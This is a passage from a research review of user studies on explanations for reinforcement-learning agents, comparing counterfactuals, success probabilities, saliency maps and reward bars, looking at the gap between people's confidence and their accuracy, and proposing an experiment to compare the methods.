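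Most counterfactual pictures of this kind did not change these agents' actions when Huber and colleagues later tested the method. Participants could still succeed just by noticing which object stayed the same, because the ship never moved in the faulty agent's counterfactuals, while other objects did.

The study is therefore good evidence that counterfactuals help people find this kind of blindness, but weak evidence about other faults. The researchers had also adjusted a training setting for the faulty agent so that its counterfactuals would contain visible changes. An agent that sees everything but has the wrong goals would leave no such clue.

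### Predicting behaviour from new starting points

An agent that works well in training may fail when it starts somewhere else. Frost and colleagues tested whether their videos, in which a second policy first leads the agent to an unusual place, would help people anticipate this. Their agent had learned to reach a goal in a four-room grid but had usually started in the same room. Mechanical Turk workers watched ten videos of the agent, then answered ten questions about how it would behave from other starting points.

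The comparison groups also watched ten videos, but all began in the familiar room. One group saw randomly chosen runs, and the other saw runs in which the agent was most certain of an action. None of these runs passed through the room the questions were about.

In the first task, participants saw the agent in the new room and chose which of three videos showed what it did next. One wrong video came from a policy that always reached the goal, and the other showed a visibly different failure.

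| Videos watched | Right continuation (10 people per group) | Right prediction of success or failure (17 to 21 people per group) |
|---|---|---|
| Random runs | 4% | 63% |
| Runs with the most certain actions | 15% | 64% |
| Counterfactual runs | 36% | 69% |

The counterfactual group did significantly better than the other two on the first task, but guessing would give 33%. The other groups scored so far below 33% that their videos must have misled them. They had repeatedly watched the agent succeed, and probably chose the video in which it succeeded. The counterfactual videos seem to have removed the false belief that the agent would succeed, without teaching people what it would do instead.

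In the second task, participants predicted only whether the agent would succeed, and the differences between groups were not significant. Each of the two agents could succeed from only one of the four rooms, and the questions covered all four. If the rooms came up equally often, a person who always predicted failure would have been right 75% of the time, which is better than even the 69% accuracy in this task.

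Frost and colleagues suggest that crowd workers had little time to study the agent and began with assumptions, for example that an agent will do well everywhere if it does well in one place. They propose testing the videos on developers, who would know the task better.

### Finding the cause of a failure

The most direct way to test an explanation given after an agent fails is to check whether people can say what went wrong. Two studies tested this and got opposite results.

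*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) tested counterfactual pictures on 70 people recruited through Prolific. The agent already had a *world model*, a network that predicts what will happen after each action. The researchers trained a second network on the same data in reverse order to predict what the world must have looked like before each action. Given an action the user expected, this reverse model draws the situation in which the agent would have taken it.

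Participants watched a simulated robot fail to make coffee in four scenarios. The recipes used strange ingredients, such as lava, so that people couldn't rely on common sense. In each scenario, the researchers had removed, moved or blocked one object in the robot's surroundings. Participants had to choose the object from a list of four and what had happened to it from another list of four, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

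All participants saw a video and four snapshots of the robot at work. The 37 people in the explanation group also saw, next to each snapshot, a picture of what the robot had expected. These pictures made them significantly better at finding the cause. Singh and colleagues also report greater satisfaction and trust, and less mental effort.

The pictures made the task much like spot the difference. If a table appears in the expected scene but not in the real one, the missing table is an obvious answer. The researchers had also trained the robot only in scenes with no moved or missing objects, which made its expectations unusually clear. An agent trained to cope with changes might not have a single "expected" scene. The researchers suggest that people could use such pictures to get the behaviour they want, for example by putting an object back, but the diagnosis task did not test this.

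In the ACTER study, Gajcin and Dusparic asked 60 people recruited through Prolific to diagnose car crashes. Each participant first saw ten crashes with explanations. One group saw ACTER's full explanations, which identified an action before the crash and gave an alternative that would have prevented it. The other group saw only which action could have been changed. Participants then saw ten new crashes without explanations and had to identify the action to change and what the car should have done instead. Gajcin and Dusparic dropped one of these ten because of a display error.

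| | Full explanation | Action only |
|---|---|---|
| Found the action to change | 42.59% | 42.22% |
| Found the right alternative | 17.03% | 18.5% |

With 30 people in each group and nine crashes per person, these percentages correspond to 115 and 114 correct answers out of 270 for the first question, and 46 and 50 for the second. Seeing the alternatives for ten crashes made practically no difference to how well people answered questions about the next nine.

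The first result is not very surprising, because both groups had received the same information about which action to change. The second is more informative, because the group that had seen solutions still did no better at finding one than the group that had seen none.

The study could have missed a small benefit. Even if we treat the answers as independent, the margin of error for the difference on the first question is about plus or minus eight percentage points. RACCER's five-point advantage in predicting actions would fit within that margin. The study also had no group without explanations, so we can't tell whether both kinds of explanation helped equally or neither helped. If participants could choose any of the five actions before a crash, guessing would have been right 20% of the time. They did about twice as well, but ordinary knowledge of driving might explain that.

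Gajcin and Dusparic suspect that the task was too complex. Earlier studies had mostly shown people one situation and one explanation at a time, whereas participants in this study had to connect several actions with a later crash. Gajcin and Dusparic suggest combining counterfactuals with other kinds of explanation, and Amitai and colleagues' results offer some support for this.

Another possible reason is that explaining one crash does little to help people understand the next. Moving right may prevent a crash when the right lane is free and cause one when it isn't. People might learn that the car should have moved right in the first crash, slowed down in the second and moved left in the third, but they would still have to work out the rule behind these answers. ACTER doesn't provide that rule, and ten examples may be too few to infer it from.

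### False confidence

ACTER's full explanations did not improve people's answers, but people rated them as significantly more useful, detailed and actionable. They also agreed more strongly that the explanations made them confident that they understood the agent (p = 0.0342). Gajcin and Dusparic call this worrying, because someone who wrongly believes they understand an agent may rely on it when they shouldn't.

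Gajcin and Dusparic designed the ACTER study partly to follow up Celar and Byrne (2023), who compared counterfactual explanations of AI systems' decisions, which say what would have changed a decision, with causal ones, which give the reason for it. According to Gajcin and Dusparic, Celar and Byrne found that counterfactuals could give people false confidence when they predicted a system's decisions. Those systems made single decisions instead of long series of actions, so if people gain false confidence there too, the length of ACTER's task can't be the whole explanation.

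The evidence from ACTER is fairly weak. The researchers used one-tailed tests on eight ratings, and four had p-values below 0.05. A standard correction for eight tests would require a p-value below about 0.006, which none of the four meets. A two-tailed test of confidence would have given a p-value of about 0.07.

Participants also rated their confidence only once, at the end, so the study can't show whether they were especially confident in their wrong answers. Their confidence may even have been partly justified, because people who saw the full explanations knew what would have prevented each of the ten crashes they had studied. They would be wrong, though, to think this knowledge applied to other crashes. A better test would compare people's confidence in each answer with how often they are right.

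Counterfactuals do not always make people more confident. In Amitai and colleagues' first study, average confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether people saw COViz, the bar chart or both, with no significant differences. The combination made people more accurate but not more confident. In Olson and colleagues' study, the number of people who said they couldn't tell which agent was faulty rose from two to seven with the confusing real images. Poor explanations can therefore also make people more doubtful, which is safer than false confidence if they act on the doubt.

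### Why some tasks showed a benefit

The results partly support Gajcin and Dusparic's suggestion that complexity makes counterfactuals less useful. A single Pacman picture is easier to understand than five moves on a busy highway. But people could diagnose the coffee robot's failures even though making coffee took many steps, and they predicted what the agent would do in Frost and colleagues' very simple grid little better than chance. The number of steps may matter less than whether the explanation shows the important moment, as the coffee robot's snapshots did.

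The comparison group explains more of the difference in results. Experiential Explanations, GANterfactual-RL and the coffee robot's pictures all had a clear advantage over no explanation. When the comparison group also had a reasonable explanation, the advantage was often smaller or uncertain. Experiential Explanations did not significantly outperform Q-values, and ACTER did not outperform a version of itself without the alternatives. Amitai and colleagues' combined display, however, clearly improved on the bar chart alone.

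Comparing counterfactual explanations with no explanation can't show that the counterfactual part caused an improvement, because any extra information might have helped. ACTER's comparison isolates that part much better, and it is the one that found no difference.

The results are easiest to explain by how close each question was to what participants had seen.

| Method | What the explanation showed | What people had to work out | Benefit |
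|---|---|---|---|
| Generated Space Invaders pictures | Which objects changed and which never did | Which object one agent couldn't see | Large |
| Coffee robot's expected scenes | The surroundings before the tampering | What someone had tampered with | Significant |
| Experiential Explanations | Which shapes were dangerous | Which route avoided those shapes | Significant only against no explanation |
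| GANterfactual-RL | How objects would have to change | Which object mattered most | Significant |
| RACCER | When the agent would chop or shoot | What it would do in new situations | Small |
| Counterfactual runs | The agent's behaviour in other rooms | Its behaviour in another run | Barely better than guessing |
| ACTER | How to prevent one crash | How to prevent a different crash | None |
| GANterfactual-RL and RACCER | Examples of each agent's choices | Which agent suited a job | None |

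In the first four rows, people could find the answer largely by noticing something in the explanation. In the other rows, they had to apply the explanation to a new situation or combine it with knowledge of the game. The studies also differed in their participants, games and scoring, so this pattern is not proof.

A question can be fair even if it is close to the explanation. An engineer investigating a crash would normally have an explanation of that crash and would not have to rely on memories of ten others. In this respect, the coffee study resembles real use more than the ACTER study does. If the engineer only needs to know what went wrong this time, a picture that makes the answer obvious is a good explanation.

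People deciding whether to trust an agent in the future need knowledge that applies to new cases. So do people who must take over the controls before a crash, when there is no failure yet to explain. ACTER's test is closer to their situation, and its result gives little reason to expect that reading about past failures will prepare them.

One experiment could test whether ACTER's counterfactuals help people investigate crashes and whether they help train people to supervise the car. Participants would diagnose some crashes with an explanation and others without one, and a separate group would receive no explanations. If the counterfactuals helped only with the crashes they described, designers could still offer them to investigators while looking for another way to train supervisors.

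## Comparisons of explanation methods and the gap between opinion and performance

Most studies of counterfactuals compared one method with a similar method or with no explanation. Towers and colleagues gave the same 100 people four very different kinds of explanation and asked them each time what the agent was trying to achieve. The four did not include success probabilities or counterfactuals, but the study is still relevant to both because it recorded how often people were right, how confident they felt and how well they thought they understood.

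### What Ms. Pacman wants

Towers and colleagues trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman, each for 10 million steps with a different reward. The first gained a point for every dot it ate. The second gained a point for every energy pill or ghost it ate (Ms. Pacman can eat ghosts for a short time after eating a pill). The third gained half a point for every time step it stayed alive. The fourth lost half a point per time step, so it scored higher by dying sooner. They included this last goal because people who debug agents need to recognize behaviour that makes no sense to a human player.

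Participants recruited through Prolific saw a game situation with an explanation of one agent's decision and picked the agent's goal from four options. Each person answered four questions for each kind of explanation, which gave 400 answers per kind. Random guessing would get 25% right.

| Explanation | What participants saw | Right answers | People with at least 3 of 4 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar past behaviour | A video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 44 |
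| Forecast rewards | Text and a chart of the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 9 |
| Next action | A sentence describing the agent's next action | 28.7% | 8 |
| Saliency map | An image highlighting what most influenced the next action | 22.5% | 5 |

About five people in 100 would get at least three questions right by guessing, so only the video clearly enabled some people to identify goals reliably.

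The forecasts ranked second largely because of one agent. With forecasts, participants were right 50.5% of the time about the agent whose goal was to die, probably because it was the only one with negative rewards, and they did little better than chance on the other three. With the next-action sentence, accuracy similarly peaked at 46.5%, for the agent whose goal was to survive. But participants answered "survive" to 36% of all next-action questions, so their tendency to give that answer explains much of the 46.5%.

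The video helped participants identify every goal, but some more than others. They correctly identified the goal of the agent that hunted pills and ghosts 69.3% of the time. For the agent that ate dots, they were right 40.5% of the time and mistook it for the hunter slightly more often. With the saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four agents. The researchers suggest that participants assumed the agent would look at whatever a human with the same goal would look at.

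Two of the four methods, the video and the forecasts, come from Towers's own earlier research. The video is the closest to watching the agent play, and it may have helped mainly by showing more behaviour. The study had no group without an explanation, so it could not test this. Gyevnar and Towers suggest that a plain description of the next action can sometimes serve as the "no explanation" condition. Compared with that baseline, results were about 24 percentage points higher with the video, six points higher with the forecasts, and six points lower with the saliency map.

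### Confidence and self-reported understanding

Participants rated their confidence in every answer on a five-point scale. After each set of four questions, they also rated how well the explanation had helped them understand the agent's goal. This table pools the published counts, and "confident" answers are those marked "confident" or "very confident".

| Explanation | Confident answers | Share of confident answers that were right | Share of other answers that were right | Understanding (1 to 5) |
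|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar past behaviour | 68% | 57% | 46% | 3.56 |
| Forecast rewards | 45% | 37% | 34% | 3.01 |
| Next action | 55% | 28% | 30% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 47% | 24% | 22% | 3.23 |

Participants were confident in 859 of their 1,600 answers, and 62% of those confident answers were wrong. Confidence was a useful sign of accuracy only with the video. With the next-action sentence, accuracy seems to have been unrelated to confidence. Towers and colleagues describe accuracy as falling with each increase in confidence, but it was almost the same at the three middle confidence levels (28.6%, 28.7% and 29.7%), and the lowest level contains only nine answers.

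The ratings of understanding were also a poor guide to accuracy, although participants did best with the method they rated highest. They rated the next-action sentence almost as helpful as the video, but got little more than half as many answers right with it. They gave the forecasts the lowest ratings for understanding, ease and overall confidence, even though the forecasts came second in accuracy.

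Noise may partly explain the weak link between opinion and accuracy. Some participants said the explanations or the task confused them, and the survey had no attention checks after the opening questions. Four questions per explanation are also too few to measure one person's accuracy well. Careless or confused answers would lower accuracy and hide a real link between accuracy and confidence, but they would not easily explain why people felt so confident.

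### What carries over to percentages and counterfactuals

Of the four methods, forecast rewards are closest to a success probability, since both express the agent's expectations as numbers. Participants seem to have used little of the forecasts besides the minus sign. A percentage is a more familiar unit and might work better, but goal identification isn't a fair test of it, because the explanation either names the goal or gives no information about it.

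Counterfactual pictures would suit the task better. In Huber and colleagues' Pacman study, participants answered a similar question more accurately with such pictures than without them. That study used different agents and scoring, so its result can't be compared directly with the video's 53%.

The finding about ratings applies more directly here. Non-experts in the 2022 survey called percentages useful, but they did not have to use them for a task. Participants in the study by Towers and colleagues gave a similar opinion of an explanatory sentence, although their performance with it was close to chance.

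### The case for measuring performance

Gyevnar and Towers use *actionability* to mean an explanation's power to change people's behaviour. They group possible tests of actionability by whether people use the explanation to debug an agent or to work alongside one.

For debugging, researchers could ask about the agent's *sub-goal*, which lies between its next action and its overall goal. A sub-goal is the agent's target for the next few moves, such as crossing the nearest bridge. If the question is about sub-goals, the explanation can still mention both the next action and the final goal. But there is no objective way to establish an agent's true sub-goal, so researchers would have to label situations by hand.

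For teamwork, Gyevnar and Towers cite a study that measured how well people solved chess puzzles with explanations from a program. They also propose counting conflicts, such as a person and an agent attempting the same job or blocking each other. Time is easy to record in either setting, but it is a noisy measure. In the Ms. Pacman study, participants took about as long to give right answers as wrong ones with three of the four explanations.

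In another of their debugging tests, participants identify what would have to change for the agent to act differently. They could choose from a list of changes or edit the scene until the agent's action changed. Researchers can check an answer by running the agent, but proving that a change is the smallest possible takes a lot of computation.

If a study asks participants what would change the agent's action, a counterfactual explanation usually contains the answer. For example, a participant who reads that the soldier would have attacked if the villager had been three tiles closer can copy that sentence when asked what would make the soldier attack. A participant who saw a success probability would have to work the answer out, so a comparison would favour the counterfactual without showing that anyone understood it.

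Researchers can avoid this by asking about a new situation, as the RACCER study did, or about a different action in the same situation. Participants then have to apply the explanation to a new case. Success probabilities can also give away the answer when participants are asked to predict the agent's next action. If going left has a 90% chance of success and going right has a 70% chance, anyone can guess that the agent will go left.

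### The case for keeping ratings

Performance tests show a similar gap. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes two online experiments with a simulated AI that judged whether a plate of food contained more than a certain share of fat. The AI was right 75% of the time, and its explanations showed either four similar plates or a list of the main ingredients it had recognized.

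In one experiment, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide. They preferred and trusted explanations that showed similar plates of food over those that listed ingredients. In a second, more realistic experiment, people judged the food themselves with the AI's advice. They preferred and trusted the ingredient lists, even though they were better at noticing the AI's mistakes when they saw similar plates.

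Buçinca and colleagues argue that a prediction task forces people to study an explanation that they could skim or ignore when making a decision. Gyevnar and Towers both used prediction tasks, asking about an agent's next action or goal, so good scores may not mean that an explanation helps anyone supervise a robot. Buçinca's food study involved single decisions, so it gives reason to suspect the same problem with agents but doesn't show that it occurs.

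Ratings are still useful for predicting whether people will adopt a method and for exposing false confidence, the two uses Gyevnar and Towers give. Adoption matters for explanations like the reward forecasts because a robot's owner may close a chart that paid participants would work through despite disliking it.

Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani that shows the danger of relying on ratings alone. Participants trusted a biased model almost ten times as much when misleading explanations hid its bias as when truthful explanations revealed it.

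### Saliency maps, causes and reward bars

Earlier studies of other explanation types show how much the choice of test matters. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), participants watched two agents play Breakout, one of which had learned to rely on hint dots added to the screen. Before seeing saliency maps, 68% thought that this agent attended mainly to the ball. Afterwards, 68% said it attended to the dots. The maps worked well here because the fault lay in what the agent attended to. The Ms. Pacman question was about the agent's goals, which saliency maps don't show.

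Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested saliency maps and *reward bars*, which show how much each type of reward contributes to an action's Q-value. Their 124 participants came from a university, but none studied computer science or had taken an AI course. In two-hour laboratory sessions, they followed a tank through 14 decisions in a simple strategy game. For each decision, they predicted which of four objects the tank would attack, then saw its choice with maps, bars, both or neither. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions.

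Only the group with both kinds of explanation described the agent significantly better than the group with neither (p = 0.005). The bars also showed that the agent wrongly predicted penalties for hitting its allies when it was attacking enemies, because it had sometimes hit allies at random during training. All eight people who noticed this flaw had seen the bars.

The study also shows that people can get better at describing an agent without getting better at predicting it. No group's predictions improved over the 14 decisions, and at three of those decisions the people with both explanations did worst and those with neither did best. Having both also added more time than maps alone and bars alone added combined. The group with both ran out of time 17 times, against 10 for the other three groups combined. Designers who show a percentage and a counterfactual together should expect a similar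 delay.

Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, explained an agent's actions by their effects. For an agent playing the strategy game StarCraft II, the researchers drew a diagram of what influences what, and the program learned the strength of each influence during training. When asked why it didn't build barracks, the agent could give a contrastive reason instead of two percentages: it needed more supply depots to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

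The researchers divided 120 people among four groups. Each person watched five clips with explanations, then predicted the agent's next action in eight new ones, scoring two points for a right answer and one for "I don't know". The group with causal explanations averaged 10.90 points out of 16, and the group with more detailed causal explanations averaged 10.20. People who only read which variable an action was likely to increase averaged 8.97, and those with no explanation averaged 8.53, barely more than the 8 points for always answering "I don't know". The first group scored significantly higher than the last two (p = 0.034 and 0.006).

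Participants' opinions only partly matched their performance. They rated the causal explanations as significantly more complete, sufficient and satisfying than the simpler ones, but they did not report significantly better understanding, although their predictions suggest they understood the agent better. Trust didn't differ significantly either. Madumal and colleagues suggest that the agent may not have been a trustworthy player, in which case low trust would be correct. Participants could ask both "why?" and "why not?", so we can't tell from this study how much the contrastive replies contributed.

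Reward bars helped most clearly in two experiments from *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022). After exclusions, 127 people judged agents driving on a highway and 159 judged Pacman agents. For each pair of rewards, such as speed and keeping to the right-hand lane, they said which one the agent valued more or whether it was indifferent. Half of the groups saw reward bars. The groups also differed in whether they saw typical scenes or scenes where the choice of action mattered most.

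The bars improved accuracy in both games. Carefully chosen scenes helped only in Pacman, and adding them to the bars did not significantly improve accuracy overall, though it may have helped in close cases. For a driving agent that earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, accuracy was 55% with bars and chosen scenes, 44% with bars and typical scenes, and at most 26% without bars.

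People shown bars of how much reward the agent expected from each source did better than people who watched videos of the important scenes, but were no more confident or satisfied. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the bars may have suited the task too well, since they nearly give the answer. Towers and colleagues' forecasts instead broke down the expected reward by time, which showed when rewards would come but not what they were for.

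### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies are mostly small. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), 20 people used two kinds of summary to answer questions about how several agents coordinate their tasks. They did better with the new summary than with separate flowcharts for each agent, but showed only a limited preference for it in their ratings. The researchers suspect that people liked the flowcharts because flowcharts were familiar to them.

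In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) developed a method that learns a causal diagram from recorded games, whereas Madumal and colleagues had to draw theirs themselves. An arrow might show that more archers on one side mean fewer heavy fighters on the other. Zhang's team tested the method on eight strategy-game experts, each with more than seven years of play. Each expert made predictions about an agent's game both with and without the diagrams. Without the diagrams, they could look back at earlier moves and see which features had influenced the agent.

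The experts got all eight predictions right with the diagrams and four of eight without them. If each person made one prediction per condition and the diagrams had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in eight. The experts rated the diagrams for single situations 4.63 out of 5 for understanding and 4.00 for being able to anticipate the agent. They did not rate the alternative on the same scales, so these figures can't show a preference. Zhang and colleagues call the study exploratory, and it provides little evidence about novices. Even one of the experts needed help to see that two arrows pointing in opposite directions represented a trade-off.

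In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) replaced a Ms. Pacman agent's neural network with a decision tree that imitates it. They gave 50 people the tree and four game situations, asked which action the tree would choose, and recorded response times and a trust rating from 1 to 5. All participants used the same tree, so the study can't show that the tree helped more than another explanation or no explanation. The paper concludes that the method preserves human comprehension and trust, but its text gives no average accuracy or trust rating.

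Tracing the decision tree is also a weak test of understanding. In the paper's worked example, feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is below 1.97 and feature 11 is below 20.08, so the agent takes action 7. A participant can follow these steps without learning whether the agent is chasing a ghost or fleeing from one, because the features have no meaning in the game. The questions in the appendix give values only for features 2, 4 and 12, but the printed tree starts with feature 13, so participants may have used a different tree.

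In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026), people worked with an agent on a fast-paced task and received spoken, written or no explanations. All the groups reached about the same best scores, but the group given spoken explanations improved fastest. A study that measured only the best score would have found no benefit. The researchers say that the pattern needs confirming.

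### How few methods reach a user study

The number of user studies in explainable reinforcement learning has grown with the field, but the share of papers that include one has hardly changed. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, from 2022, found 12 user studies in 49 papers (24%). A 2024 review by Milani and others, cited by Towers and colleagues, found 16 in 74 (22%). A 2025 survey with the same title as the 2022 one found that 55 of 238 papers (23%) tested their method on people.

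Explainable AI papers as a whole seem to test explanations with people less often, although the figure depends on which papers are counted. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) puts the share that do at 0.7%. The researchers searched for papers that mention human testing in the title or abstract and found 237, of which 54% contained an evaluation with people. The search would miss studies that don't mention it there. *Position* (2026), a paper on the foundations of explainability research, gives 11% for a sample that leaves out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. In the same sample, 56% of papers claimed to test whether their explanations matched the model.

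### An experiment that would compare them directly

Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, recommend user studies that compare explanations in different forms, such as images, tables and text, using objective measures of success. Nobody seems to have done this for success probabilities and counterfactuals. A suitable experiment would show four groups the same decisions by the same agent, with success probabilities, counterfactuals, both or neither.

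The agent could be a simulated delivery robot that learned to cross a building with blocked corridors and slippery floors. The researchers would freeze its policy and estimate the success probabilities from 1,000 runs of each action in each situation. They would test every counterfactual on the agent and keep only those that changed its action. Without these checks, a poor result might be due to inaccurate probabilities or counterfactuals, even if accurate ones would help.

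All four groups would read "I went left." The percentage group would also read that going left from that point succeeds in 90 of 100 runs and going right in 70. The counterfactual group would also read that the robot would have gone right if the right-hand corridor had been clear. Both explanations would concern the same rejected action, which removes a difference that made the 2022 survey hard to interpret. A fifth group could read an ordinary reason, such as "the right-hand corridor is blocked", to test whether either method is better than that.

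Each participant would do three tasks.

| Task | Explanation on screen? | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Let the robot continue or take over, at a small cost | Yes | Points earned |
| Predict the robot's action in a new situation | No | Share right |
| Find which of two robots can't detect slippery floors | Yes | Right robot and right fault |

Percentages should help most with the first task, because they bear directly on whether to step in. Counterfactuals should help most with the third, because a slippery floor would never appear in the faulty robot's explanations. A percentage could also reveal the fault by dropping wherever the floor is wet. Participants don't see the explanations during the second task, because a pair of percentages would reveal the action. The group that gets both percentages and counterfactuals might do best on every task, or might run out of time, as Anderson and colleagues'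 participants did.

Participants would state how likely they thought each of their answers was to be right. Someone who averages 80% confidence and 60% accuracy is overconfident by 20 percentage points, and the researchers could compare that gap across groups. Participants would rate usefulness and trust at the end. The researchers should choose their statistical tests in advance, look for differences in either direction and apply the same exclusion rules to every group, including the group given nothing to read.

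The experiment would need about 640 people, roughly four times the number in Septon and colleagues' Pacman experiment. That would put 160 in each of the four main groups, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points between two groups. This assumes that people's scores on the prediction task typically differ from their group's average by 16 points. With 40 people per group, the researchers could expect to detect only differences of about ten points or more, and could easily miss a smaller but useful benefit.
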